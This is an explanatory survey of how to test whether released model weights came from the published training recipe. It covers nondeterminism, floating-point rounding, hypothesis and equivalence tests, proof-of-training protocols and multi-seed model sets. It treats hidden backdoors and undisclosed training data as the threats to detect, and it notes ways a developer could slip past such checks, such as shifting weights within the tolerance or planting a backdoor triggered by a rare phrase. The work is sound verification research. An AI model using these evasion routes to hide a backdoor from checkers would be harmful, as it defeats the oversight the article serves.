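# Testing released model weights against the variation of honest retraining

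## Why retraining rarely reproduces released weights exactly

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. Developers obtain these numbers by training, a long computation over example data. Many developers publish the finished weights so that others can run the model, and some also publish the code and data that they say produced them. To test that claim, an outsider can retrain the model by the stated method and compare the result with the published weights. Honest retraining rarely gives exactly the same numbers, so a difference alone does not show that the claim is false, and the outsider needs a rule for how much difference to accept.

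Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) observe in *OPEN-1B* that the developers of models such as OLMo and Pythia publish their data and training method along with the weights. Yet a user who follows the method exactly still gets slightly different weights, and so cannot confirm that the developer followed it too. If the developer's account is false, undisclosed data or a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that particular inputs trigger) could therefore go unnoticed, and an attacker may need only a few data points to plant a backdoor.

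The *release* here means the published weights whose origin is in question. The *recipe* is the stated code, data, architecture (the arrangement of the network's layers) and hyperparameters (settings such as the number of training steps), but not the random seed. A *reproduction* is a training run that honestly follows the recipe, for comparison with the release.

### How training produces weights

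Training usually starts from random weights and changes them in small steps. At each step the program takes a batch of training examples, runs the model on them and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. It then computes the gradient, which gives for each weight the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved. Finally it moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

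new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The factor η is the learning rate, and the rule for this update is called the optimizer. Most current optimizers also keep running averages of past gradients, but the loop is the same. A large run repeats this loop many thousands of times.

Training programs get their randomness from a pseudorandom number generator, which turns one starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of random-looking numbers. The program uses this sequence to draw the initial weights and shuffle the order of the training examples. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), for instance, each new seed for a three-billion-parameter language model changed the initial weights and the data order, while the rest of the training setup stayed the same.

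A checkpoint is a saved copy of a training run's state at some step. Resuming training exactly requires more than the weights, so *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), a system for verifying training runs, also stores the optimizer's state, the batch order and the state of any random alterations to the examples. Developers of ordinary open-weight models publish only the weights from the final checkpoint.

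### What a matching file hash proves

Download pages often list a hash, or digest, beside the weights. A hash function computes this short string from a file of any length; SHA-256, a common choice, gives 256 bits. Digests are used to detect whether a file has changed, because any change will very probably produce a different digest, according to *Secure Hash Standard* (Dang, 2015), issued by the US standards institute NIST. A user whose copy yields the listed digest can be confident of having the same file that the developer hashed.

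A digital signature also identifies the publisher. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which the publisher signs a list of a model's files and their hashes. Anyone can then check that the expected party published the model and that nobody has altered it since.

Neither check covers what happened before the weights were hashed. A developer who trained on secret data, then hashed and signed the result, would pass both. The signing format's designers plan to let publishers attach the sources of the training data and the hardware used, but a signature on such a statement only shows who made it and that the wording has not changed, so the statement could still be false.

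A hash also cannot measure how close a reproduction is to the release. If the two differ in the last bit of one weight out of a billion, their digests will almost certainly differ, and will look as unrelated as those of two different models. Comparing hashes can therefore test the recipe only where retraining gives identical bits.

### Where two honest runs part company

The most obvious causes are the deliberate random choices made in training. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) list the initial weights, the shuffling of the data, random alterations of the examples, and dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step. Nguyen and colleagues stress that two runs with different initial weights end at different and equally valid solutions. There is therefore no single correct set of weights to recompute.

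Publishing the seed removes only some of this variation. According to Donaghy and colleagues, a CPU, an Nvidia GPU (the type of chip used for most training) and an Apple GPU produce three different sequences of random numbers from the same seed. Conventional data-loading software also changes the batch order when the number of parallel workers changes. A checker can avoid both problems by obtaining the actual starting weights and data order instead of regenerating them from the seed. A *replay* is a reproduction that fixes the starting weights, the data order and the seed, so that only the arithmetic of the hardware and software can still differ.

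That arithmetic is not exact. Computers store most real numbers in floating-point form, as a fixed number of significant binary digits multiplied by a power of two, and they round after nearly every operation. Double precision, the 64-bit format, keeps 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones. It can hold every whole number up to 2⁵³, roughly 9.007 × 10¹⁵; from there to 2⁵⁴ it can hold only the even ones. The number 10¹⁶ lies in this second range, so 10¹⁶ + 1 has no exact representation. It falls halfway between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁶ + 2, and the usual rule for ties returns 10¹⁶. The order of the operations then decides the answer:

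(10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶ = 0

(10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

*What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Goldberg, 1991) gives the same demonstration with 10³⁰. In training, changing the order of addition more often alters only the last digit or two of a sum. But training mostly uses shorter number formats, in which rounding affects results sooner. The 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, so 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216.

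A neural network's computation consists largely of long sums. Each number in the product of two matrices may be a sum of thousands of terms, which a GPU splits among many small processing units before combining the partial sums. Splitting the work differently changes the order of the additions. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, trained an eight-billion-parameter language model on four GPUs instead of two, with all else identical, and got a different run. Repeating the two-GPU run reproduced it bit for bit, so the difference came from the layout of the work rather than chance. The size of the effect depends on the number format. Switching from two GPUs to four changed 18 times as many of the model's output tokens (the word fragments it predicts) with a 4-bit format as with a 16-bit one.

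Some differences arise between runs on the same machine. *Reproducible LoRA Inference Through Deterministic Split-K Reduction* (2026) examines code that uses atomic additions, in which groups of threads add their partial results to a shared total in an order that can vary each time. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that such additions were the only truly random element in its experiments and occurred only in a few specialised routines. Elsewhere, the software and input shapes determined the order. Those experiments ran finished models, whereas training also includes a backward pass, which computes the gradient. *Reproducibility* (2026), part of the documentation for the widely used training library PyTorch, lists several fast implementations of attention, a core operation of language models, whose backward pass is nondeterministic by default.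 PyTorch can also time several algorithms and keep the fastest, and timing noise may change which one it selects. Users can turn on deterministic settings, but these often reduce speed.

Those settings do not make different kinds of hardware agree. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism, which means getting the same result every time on the same machine, from reproducibility, which means getting the same bits on any machine. Libraries select different routines for different GPU generations. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that the generations also differ in how their matrix units round and carry digits internally, which official documentation does not describe but which affects the results. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained models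 on three types of Nvidia GPU with the same software version, seed and deterministic settings. The models still diverged, but recording and sharing rounding decisions restored exact agreement. By contrast, *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that models trained for 10,000 steps on CPUs had identical weights once every other source of randomness was fixed.

### How training amplifies a small difference

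A discrepancy in the last digit can grow during training. Summers and Dinneen tested this with a 14-layer image classifier. They trained it once under fully deterministic conditions, then again after changing one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount that the 32-bit format allows. The two models had accuracies of 25.74% and 25.56% after one pass through the data, and 41.27% and 30.85% after three. Both reached about 90% by the end, but models with similar accuracy can still make different predictions. When Summers and Dinneen trained 100 models that differed only through low-level arithmetic, pairs of them disagreed on 10.5% of the test images, compared with 10.7% for models with different initial weights.

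The cause is feedback, since each gradient depends on the weights that earlier gradients produced. Suppose two runs see the same batches but differ by a small amount d in one weight. After a step of the simple rule above, the difference is about

(1 − ηh) × d

where h is the curvature of the loss, the rate at which the gradient changes as the weight changes. If h lies between 0 and 2/η, the difference shrinks. If h is negative or larger than 2/η, it grows, and growth of just 1% per step would multiply it some 21,000 times in 1,000 steps.

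In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) disturbed networks at different points in training, then trained the disturbed and undisturbed copies under identical conditions. Changing a single weight early in training reliably made the copies diverge, but the same change made later did not. The distance between the copies also did not grow exponentially. Summers and Dinneen had found a weaker effect of timing: when they kept the first 50 of 500 passes identical and allowed randomness only after that, the final models varied almost as much as before. The difference in design may explain much of the disagreement, because Kwok and colleagues made one disturbance and removed all other noise, while Summers and Dinneen allowed noise through the end of training. A replay also has noise at every step, so starting it late in training gives some reason to expect a smaller gap but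 does not guarantee one. Kwok and colleagues even found that some language models became less stable with more initial training.

Both papers dealt mainly with networks far smaller than current language models, so their figures do not transfer to those models. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) reports repeat runs of four somewhat larger language models, the largest with 720 million parameters, using the same data, settings and nominal seed. The repeats did not match the originals exactly, but stayed within 0.0029 of them on the paper's performance measure. This is reassuring about performance, but it does not show how far apart the weights were.

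### Testing a claim when honest results vary

Statisticians have a standard way to test a claim when results would vary even if the claim were true. Suppose a coin's owner says it is fair, and a friend suspects it favours heads. The claim being tested, that the coin is fair, is the *null hypothesis*. The friend flips the coin 20 times and counts the heads. This count is the *test statistic*, the number used to judge the claim. Even a fair coin will not give exactly 10 heads every time. The *null distribution* gives the probability of each possible count if the coin is fair.

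Suppose the coin lands heads 16 times in 20 flips. Of the 1,048,576 equally likely sequences of 20 fair flips, 6,196 contain at least 16 heads. The *p-value*, the probability under the null hypothesis of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, is therefore about 0.006. It is not the probability that the coin is fair, which would also depend on how common biased coins are.

Before flipping, the friend chooses a *tolerance*, the largest count that will still pass. The test can then fail a fair coin, which is a *false rejection*, or pass a crooked one, which is a *false acceptance*. The rates of these errors are written α and β. The *power* of the test, 1 − β, is the chance of catching a given kind of cheating. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the rates are as follows.

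| Tolerance (heads out of 20) | False rejections, α | False acceptances, β | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 5.8% | 39% | 61% |
| 14 | 2.1% | 58% | 42% |
| 15 | 0.6% | 76% | 24% |

A stricter tolerance catches more crooked coins but also rejects more fair ones. With 20 flips, no tolerance makes both errors rare, and a coin that passes may well be crooked. But if a coin lands heads 90% of the time, a tolerance of 14 heads falsely accepts it only about 1% of the time, so β can be calculated only for a specified kind of cheating.

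In a test of released weights, the null hypothesis is that the developer's account of their origin is true, and the test statistic might be the distance between the release and a reproduction. The null distribution is hard to obtain because, unlike with coin flips, no formula predicts how far apart two honest training runs will end. The checker therefore has to estimate the spread from actual runs, such as the MultiBERTs, a set of language models trained with the same recipe but different seeds.

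Picking a small number as the tolerance is no substitute for this measurement. Goldberg considered the suggestion that programmers treat two floating-point numbers as equal whenever they lie within some error bound, and objected that somebody must still choose the bound. He added that a can be within the bound of b, and b within the bound of c, while a and c lie further apart. Similarly, two reproductions can each be within the tolerance of a release but not of each other.

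## Stating the claim and the null hypothesis

A developer who says that certain weights came from certain code and data could be making any of three claims. The first is that the code and data can produce those weights with some unspecified seed. The second is that one particular run, with a recorded seed and data order, produced them. The third is that the recorded training leads from each saved checkpoint to the next. The amount of honest variation differs between these claims, so each has its own null distribution, and a tolerance that suits one can be far too loose for another.

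### Three claims about the origin of weights

A *segment* is a stretch of training between two saved checkpoints. The three claims compare as follows.

| Claim | What the developer must disclose | What may vary if the claim is true | What the claim excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe claim: the release is one draw from the recipe | Data, code, architecture, hyperparameters, and the rules for drawing the starting weights and data order | Starting weights, data order, other random draws, arithmetic | Undisclosed data, other hyperparameters, borrowed starting weights, edits after training |
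| Run claim: the release is the result of one documented run | The same, plus the seed, the actual starting weights and the exact data order | Arithmetic only, over the whole run | The same, plus any other seed or data order |
| Segment claim: each recorded segment leads from its first checkpoint to its last | Data, code and hyperparameters, plus checkpoints with the optimizer's state and the batches between them | Arithmetic only, over one segment | Undisclosed data, altered gradients or skipped training within that segment |

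Most open-weight releases come with too little information to test any of these claims by retraining. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) distinguishes open-weight releases, which include the weights and architecture, from open-training releases, which also include the training data, procedure and hyperparameters. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes that developers also record dataset versions, library versions, the type of chip and its drivers, and a checksum of the training logs. The developer signs this record and ties it to the hash of the release, so the developer can't change the account after a test fails. The record holds the seeds and hardware details only as hashes, so a checker would still need the actual values to attempt a replay.

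The recipe claim is about a procedure, and the released weights are a single product of it. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) drew this distinction in *The MultiBERTs*, for which they trained 25 new copies of the language model BERT with different starting weights and data orders. They could not obtain BERT's exact training data, so they used a newer collection gathered by the same method. They also changed a few hyperparameters. The original BERT scored within the range of the 25 copies on most tasks, but it beat all of them at recognising duplicate questions and did worse than the copies on a question-answering test. Chance and the changed recipe could both have contributed to these gaps. A checker with an incomplete recipe likewise cannot take a mismatch as proof that the developer's account is false.

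A recipe claim should also state how the developer chose the release. Suppose a developer honestly trains 20 models and publishes the one with the best score, and a checker then trains 19 reproductions. A model picked at random from the 20 would outscore all 19 reproductions with probability 1/20, or 5%, but the best of the 20 would do so with probability 20/39, or 51%. The release would therefore often look anomalous even though the developer used the stated code and data.

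For the run claim, the null distribution can shrink to a single point. Donaghy and colleagues achieved this with their model Open-1B by making every operation give the same bits on every supported type of hardware, so an honest replay matches exactly and any mismatch disproves the claim. With ordinary software, rounding differences can grow over a whole run until a replay ends almost as far from the original as a run with a new seed, as Summers and Dinneen found for small image classifiers. A test of the run claim may then catch little more than a test of the recipe claim, even though the run claim is stronger.

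A documented training run can also be contrived. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that a developer could declare the finished weights to be the starting weights. An attacker could also arrange the training examples in an order that steers the model. They propose computing the random seed from a hash of the whole dataset and a 32-bit number that the developer picks. The seed determines the starting weights and the data order, so changing one bit of one example gives an unrelated order. The developer can still try several values of the number, which Choi and colleagues allow so that developers can run more than one experiment.

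The segment claim avoids most of the accumulated noise because each replay is short. Proof-of-Learning, an earlier scheme, relies on this claim. According to *OVIG* (2026), it records batch indices and intermediate states so that a checker can replay selected updates. The test statistic is usually the reproduction error, the distance between the recorded checkpoint and the one the replay reaches. Donaghy and colleagues published a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step, so that many volunteers can each check a small part of the run.

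Valid segments prove nothing about the release unless they form a chain. The first checkpoint must match the declared starting weights, each segment must begin where the previous one ended, and the last must end at the release. Choi and colleagues' protocol checks both ends of the chain. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that SciCheck, as they describe it, does not require a continuous chain, so someone could submit segments from one run and the model from another. Comparing the stored hashes would prevent this. Even with a complete chain, a developer could shift the weights slightly in every segment, staying within the tolerance, and end far from where honest training would have led.

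### A guarantee in two directions

Choi and colleagues define a "proof of training data" by what it must do for honest and dishonest developers alike. Suppose a developer trains on dataset D\* with hyperparameters M\* and obtains final weights W\*. The developer also hands over supporting evidence J\*, in practice the series of checkpoints. The checker's test must satisfy two conditions:

Pr[accept (D\*, M\*, J\*, W\*)] ≥ 1 − δ₁

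Pr[reject (D, M, J, W\*)] ≥ 1 − δ₂ whenever D ≠ D\*

Both δ₁ and δ₂ must be far below 1/2. The probabilities account for hardware noise, the checker's random choices and any randomness a cheat uses. In hypothesis testing terms, δ₁ is an upper bound on the false-rejection rate α, and δ₂ is an upper bound on the false-acceptance rate β. The bound on β is very demanding because it must hold for every forgery a cheat could feasibly compute, whereas β normally refers to one specified kind of cheating.

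To meet this definition, a test needs two properties. *Uniqueness* means the developer cannot find a different dataset that would produce the same weights through honest training. *Faithfulness* means the checker can detect invented checkpoints that did not come from training on the stated data. Choi and colleagues describe their own methods as heuristics that prove neither property. Taken literally, D ≠ D\* includes a dataset with one extra example, which a test that uses much less compute than retraining will almost certainly miss. The definition also covers only false datasets, so it does not apply to a developer who gives the true data but misstates the learning rate.

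Nguyen and colleagues set goals for SciCheck that match the inequalities of Choi and colleagues. *Completeness* requires the test to accept an honest training record with probability at least 1 minus the false-positive rate. *Soundness* requires it to accept a rule-breaking record with probability at most the false-negative rate. Choi and colleagues test whether a dataset produced particular final weights, whereas SciCheck tests whether a training record falls within the range that an honest scientist would produce under a given specification. SciCheck's definition does not include the final weights, which is how the gap in the chain could arise.

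Liu and Sharma explicitly include the final weights. Their protocol accepts with probability 1 if every recorded update is valid and the release appears in the record. It sets separate limits on false acceptance for records with invalid updates and for flawless records of another model's training. The perfect acceptance rate depends on treating each update as a calculation with one exact answer. If honest replays differ, the checker needs a tolerance, and δ₁ is generally no longer zero.

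### Who has to prove what

A test that accepts every release meets the first condition with δ₁ = 0, and making honesty the null hypothesis risks producing such a test. Testers usually fix α in advance and let β depend on the evidence available, so a tester with little evidence passes nearly everyone. Suppose someone flips a coin four times and wants to reject fair coins at most 5% of the time. A fair coin gives four heads with probability 1/16, or 6.25%, so even four heads can't justify rejection, and a two-headed coin would pass. Similarly, a costly or erratic recipe protects a dishonest developer, because rejection is unlikely when reproductions are few or vary widely.

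Medical researchers who make this mistake, reading a non-significant difference as proof that two treatments are alike, may have up to a 95% risk of overlooking a relevant difference, according to *Establishing Equivalence or Non-Inferiority in Clinical Trials*. The figure follows from the usual 5% significance level, because a test with almost no power rejects the null hypothesis only about 5% of the time, whether or not the treatments differ.

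In one of their checks, Choi and colleagues reverse the burden of proof, placing it on the developer. They found that language models temporarily fit the examples they have just trained on better than other examples. The null hypothesis is that a checkpoint fits the data claimed for its training segment no better than randomly chosen training data. The checker samples examples from the claimed segment and counts how many show a larger improvement in fit than the median training example. Under the null hypothesis, each example has an even chance of doing so, like a fair coin landing heads. A count too high to be likely by chance supports the developer's claim. With too few examples, the claim remains unproved. The check can show that the developer used the stated data in the stated segment, but not that the developer used no other data.

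### Equivalence testing

Drug regulators face a similar problem when a manufacturer says that a generic drug delivers the same dose to the blood as the original. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, makes non-equivalence the null hypothesis, so that the manufacturer has to disprove it. The same design could apply to a release. Let d be the difference between the release's score on some measure and the average score of models trained by the recipe, and let Δ be the largest acceptable difference, called the margin. The null hypothesis is that d ≤ −Δ or d ≥ Δ. The checker tests the two parts separately and declares equivalence only after rejecting both:

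(d̂ + Δ) / SE ≥ t and (Δ − d̂) / SE ≥ t

Here d̂ is the measured difference, SE is its standard error (the typical size of the error in d̂), and t is a cutoff from Student's t distribution, which accounts for estimating the spread from few runs. A release passes both tests at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval for d lies entirely between −Δ and Δ. A release that does not pass has not been shown to be different, and more reproductions might still show that it is equivalent.

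Schuirmann compared the two one-sided tests with the older practice of testing for any difference and then checking that the test had an estimated power of at least 80%. In his example, the margin is 20 units and the measured difference is 10. Under the older practice, the drug counts as equivalent if the standard error is 6 but not if it is 2, so a more precise measurement can make the drug fail. The two one-sided tests sensibly reverse these results. With a standard error of 6, (20 − 10)/6 = 1.67, which is below the cutoff of 1.81, so the drug fails. With a standard error of 2, the value is 5, and the drug passes.

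This example uses invented numbers to show the effect on a release. The score is the percentage of dangerous requests that a model refuses, the reproductions have a standard deviation s of 1 point, and the margin Δ is 2 points. If honesty is the null hypothesis, the release is treated as a random draw and passes when it lies within t × s × √(1 + 1/n) of the average of n reproductions. Equivalence testing treats the release as fixed and passes it when it lies within Δ − t × s/√n of that average. With normally distributed scores, an exactly measured release and a 5% error rate for each test, the limits are as follows.

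| Reproductions | Largest difference that passes if honesty is the null | Largest difference that passes as equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.6 points | None can pass |
| 3 | 5.0 points | 0.3 points |
| 5 | 3.0 points | 1.0 points |
| 20 | 2.1 points | 1.6 points |

When there are few reproductions, the first test is lenient, and the second, equivalence testing, is so strict that it fails many honest releases.

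The margin needs a justification based on harm. Schuirmann says it should be chosen by experts in medicine and "not by the statistician", because it depends on how large a difference patients can safely bear. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) likewise asks researchers to fix the margin before the trial and justify it clinically. For a model release, the spread of honest runs cannot show how large a difference is safe. If refusal rates varied by 10 points from seed to seed, a 10-point drop would be ordinary but could still be dangerous.

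Noise also matters, because a margin narrower than the spread of honest results fails honest developers. In the example above, a margin of half a point would fail about 62% of honest releases even if the checker knew the recipe's average exactly. When a trial cannot meet a justified margin, the agency advises admitting this rather than adopting whatever margin is achievable. A checker in that position could test the run or segment claim instead, where honest results may vary less.

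Equivalence testing also depends on a measurement that can detect the relevant harm. The European Medicines Agency warns that an insensitive trial makes treatments look more alike than they are, which increases the risk of falsely declaring them equivalent. A placebo group can show whether a trial can detect a difference, and a checker could include a deliberately altered model for the same purpose. A backdoor that only a rare phrase triggers would barely change an average refusal rate, so a release containing one could pass even with a very small equivalence margin. Measuring the distance between weights does not solve this, since Choi and colleagues note that small changes can insert a backdoor. A similar score also does not establish origin, because a model trained on entirely different data could refuse the same share of requests.

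## Building the null by retraining with new seeds

To estimate the null distribution for a recipe claim, the checker can follow the recipe several times with different seeds and measure the resulting models. This is expensive for large models. *Pythia* (2023) reports that its developers decided against repeated runs because 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million. Researchers have made repeated runs at smaller scales, though, and their models show how much honest runs can differ.

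### The MultiBERTs

The MultiBERTs, which Sellam and colleagues trained and analysed in 2021 and 2022, are a good template for such a set. Each of the 25 runs trained BERT-Base, a 12-layer model that predicts hidden words in a text, for two million steps with 256 text sequences per step. Only the starting weights and the data order differed between runs. Sellam and colleagues also published 140 checkpoints from earlier in training, 28 from each of five runs, so a checker can compare honest runs partway through training as well as at the end.

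Runs that look alike on one measurement can differ widely on another. Sellam and colleagues trained the models further to identify whom a pronoun refers to, then tested them on sentences about 60 occupations. Accuracy was about 62.6%, give or take 1.2 points. The test also measures bias, as the correlation between how strongly a model ties each occupation to one gender and the occupation's real gender balance. This correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, depending on the original training seed. A checker with a single reproduction at 0.15 might well suspect a release at 0.65, although both values are normal for this recipe.

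Measuring more carefully does not solve the problem. For five of the models, Sellam and colleagues repeated the pronoun training 25 times to average out its noise. The mean bias score was then 0.368 for the model from seed 0 and 0.571 for the model from seed 1 (p = 0.009). The two models do differ, but the small p-value does not show that their recipes differ, since both followed the same one. A checker who compares the release with one reproduction, and keeps measuring until the difference is statistically significant, will end up rejecting honest releases.

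### The Multi-Bootstrap

The average score of a set of models has chance error from both the training seeds and the choice of test questions. Sellam and colleagues devised the Multi-Bootstrap to account for both sources. A bootstrap estimates chance error by treating the collected sample as a stand-in for the whole population and drawing new samples from it with replacement, so an item can appear several times or not at all.

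Suppose three models answer four questions, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Model | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The average score is 75%. The Multi-Bootstrap estimates the error in this average as follows.

1. Draw three models with replacement, for example A, C and C.
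2. Separately draw four questions with replacement, for example 1, 3, 4 and 4, and use them for every model drawn.
3. Score the drawn models on the drawn questions and take the mean. Here A gets 50% and C gets 100% both times, so the mean is 83.3%.
4. Repeat many times. Sellam and colleagues used 1,000 repetitions.

The spread of these means around 75% approximates the error in the original average. Sellam and colleagues prove that the approximation becomes accurate as the numbers of models and questions both grow, so a checker with only three reproductions can take little assurance from the proof.

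The method can be used in three designs, and each has a possible role in checking a release.

| Design | What the researcher compares | How the resampling works | Possible use for a checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | Models from many seeds with one outside model | Draw seeds and questions; the outside model stays fixed | Comparing reproductions with a single release |
| Paired | Each model with a modified copy of itself | Draw the same seeds and questions for both groups | Measuring the average effect of an alteration |
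| Unpaired | Two groups of separately trained models | Draw seeds separately for each group, but the same questions | Comparing reproductions with several runs published by the developer |

Most release checks have the fixed-baseline design. Sellam and colleagues recommend computing a confidence interval for the recipe's average and reporting where the single model falls. They advise interpreting the result conservatively, because one model can't show how much others made the same way would vary. The interval describes the average rather than individual runs, so an honest release can easily fall outside it. Several published runs from the developer would help, because the checker could then use the unpaired design, which compares one training procedure with another.

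The paired design can detect small effects, so its results can overstate the power of a release check. Sellam and colleagues trained each MultiBERT for another 50,000 steps on text in which they had randomly swapped gendered pronouns. This lowered the bias score by 0.162 on average, with a p-value of 0.001. Yet the scores ran from about 0.1 to 0.7 before the change and from 0.0 to 0.4 after it, so many modified models would pass for unmodified ones. The paired design detects the change because it compares each model with its own earlier version. Someone checking a release has no such earlier version and would often miss the same change.

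Sellam and colleagues also trained 25 models from scratch on the swapped text. These models averaged a bias score of 0.192, compared with 0.256 for the models that had only received the extra steps. Resampling both seeds and occupations gave a p-value of 0.132, so the difference could be due to chance. Resampling only the seeds gave 0.005 and resampling only the occupations gave 0.053, so ignoring either source of error would have overstated the evidence.

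That warning applies to conclusions about bias in general. A checker who only wants to know where a release came from can treat the questions as fixed. The release and the reproductions all answer the same questions, so an honest release is as likely as any reproduction to get a given score, even if the questions are unrepresentative. The checker can't treat the seeds as fixed, because the goal is to learn what other honest runs would have scored.

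### Other models trained from several seeds

Stanford CRFM (2021), a research centre on large AI models, ran a similar project called Mistral (unrelated to the later French company). The team trained ten copies of GPT-2, an older text-generating model, half with 124 million parameters (weights) and half with 355 million. Each run lasted 400,000 steps and produced 610 checkpoints. The team also published the logs of its failed runs, which are useful to a checker because finished models alone do not show how often honest training fails.

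Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten much larger models, each with seven billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens each. The runs had different starting weights but the same data order. Averaged over training, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.21 points on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible ending for a passage.

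The usual 95% margin of error for a single model on that test was 0.93 points, more than four times the standard deviation between seeds. This margin reflects only the limited number of questions and can be computed without a second training run, but using it in place of reproductions would have set a loose tolerance here.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) notes that the seven-billion-parameter checkpoints are not public. It is the largest public collection of this kind, with smaller models but more runs. It adds nine new seeds to the original Pythia model at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), making ten runs per size and 50 in all. Each run has 143,000 steps and 154 checkpoints.

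In these runs, a new seed changed the contents of the training sequences as well as their order, because the training software shuffles whole documents before packing them into sequences of fixed length. A checker who reshuffled already packed sequences would not be following this procedure exactly. Van der Wal and colleagues published the shuffled data for each seed, so the runs are also useful for replays.

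Newer work covers larger models but uses fewer seeds. DataDecide, a 2025 collection of models trained on different data mixtures, has three seeds at one billion parameters. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that each of these runs trained on 100 billion tokens and that a single seed set both the starting weights and the data order. The repeated runs in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* reach three billion parameters, also with three seeds. Scores on BLiMP, a grammar test, varied by 1.6 points across the three ordinary runs.

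| Models | Source | Parameters | Seeds per size | What differed between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | Sellam and colleagues | About 110 million | 25 | Starting weights and data order |
| Mistral | Stanford CRFM | 124 and 355 million | 5 | Random seed |
| Llama-2-style models | Madaan and colleagues | 7 billion | 10 | Starting weights only |
| PolyPythias | van der Wal and colleagues | 14 to 410 million | 10 | Starting weights and packing of the data |
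| DataDecide, largest size | *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* | 1 billion | 3 | Starting weights and data order |

These sets cannot supply the null distribution for a release made with a different recipe, but a checker can use them to learn what to expect, including how often an honest run turns out badly.

### Honest runs that go wrong

Most PolyPythias runs of the same size reached similar accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues looked for runs more than two standard deviations from the average for their size on four tasks where every model beat random guessing. Of the 50 runs, they found two, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters. These were also the only runs with loss spikes, sudden jumps in the loss during training. Statistics of the weights, such as their variance, set both runs apart from the others long before their accuracy fell.

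Two of the ten runs at one size were unusual, which is a high proportion, but ten runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 56%.

Unusual runs can also be harder to detect in small sets. An extreme result pulls the average towards itself and inflates the standard deviation, so in a set of n runs no result can lie more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the average. For ten runs the limit is 2.85. For five runs it is 1.79, so a two-standard-deviation rule could never flag a run, even one that had failed completely.

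A run can also diverge, meaning its loss rises and stays high. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) show four runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model that differed only in their seed. Two diverged, one had a loss spike and recovered, and one trained smoothly. However, the researchers had deliberately made training harder by adding random tokens, which made up 15% of the resulting data. With clean data and the same settings, none of 20 seeds diverged at any model size they studied.

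This result is reassuring but does not rule out rare failures. If 14% of runs diverged, a set of 20 would contain no divergent run about 5% of the time. The risk also depends on the recipe. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models diverged more often at a given level of noise, and that adding layers raised the risk much more than making layers wider. A model with 35 layers diverged in 15% of runs when only 5% of its data was noise. A checker therefore cannot assume a large model will train as reliably as a small one on the same data.

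Honest retraining can apparently produce a *heavy-tailed* distribution, with most runs close together and a few far off. In such a distribution, extreme results are much more common than a bell curve predicts. This causes problems whether or not the reproductions include one of the extreme runs.

Suppose 4% of honest runs go wrong, which was the overall rate among the 50 PolyPythias runs. Ten reproductions would then include no such run about 66% of the time. In that case, the checker would see only the narrow central group and might reject an honest release whose own run went wrong.

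Suppose that nine reproductions have a standard deviation of one point and a tenth scores 20 points below their average. The standard deviation of all ten is 6.4 points. A tolerance based on all ten would be more than six times as wide as one based on the nine, so an altered release that scored five points too low would pass easily.

Before seeing any results, the checker therefore needs to set a rule for which reproductions count. A developer would not normally publish a model whose training had diverged. If the developer discards or restarts such runs, the checker should do the same with the reproductions, because the released model went through that selection. A checker who drops every reproduction that looks odd will make the null distribution too narrow.

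The null should exclude runs that did not follow the recipe, and a run's label is not enough to identify them. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* reports that three of four extra-seed runs at smaller sizes in DataDecide trained past their planned end. One reached step 351,260, although the original run stopped at 38,157. Intermediate checkpoints from these runs might not be comparable either, because the learning rate may have followed a different schedule. The training logs and optimizer state would help show which schedule a run followed, but DataDecide does not include the optimizer state.

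Other cases are harder to judge. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) left out seed 21 of the Mistral models because of a known issue with the larger model trained from it. A checker would want to know whether the issue was a mistake in that run or something the recipe sometimes produces. The Mistral team had trouble telling the two apart. Its early runs often crashed because numbers in the attention calculation grew too large for a 16-bit format. The team fixed this by using 32 bits there, but some runs completed afterwards still showed signs of possible "structural flaws" that it could not explain.

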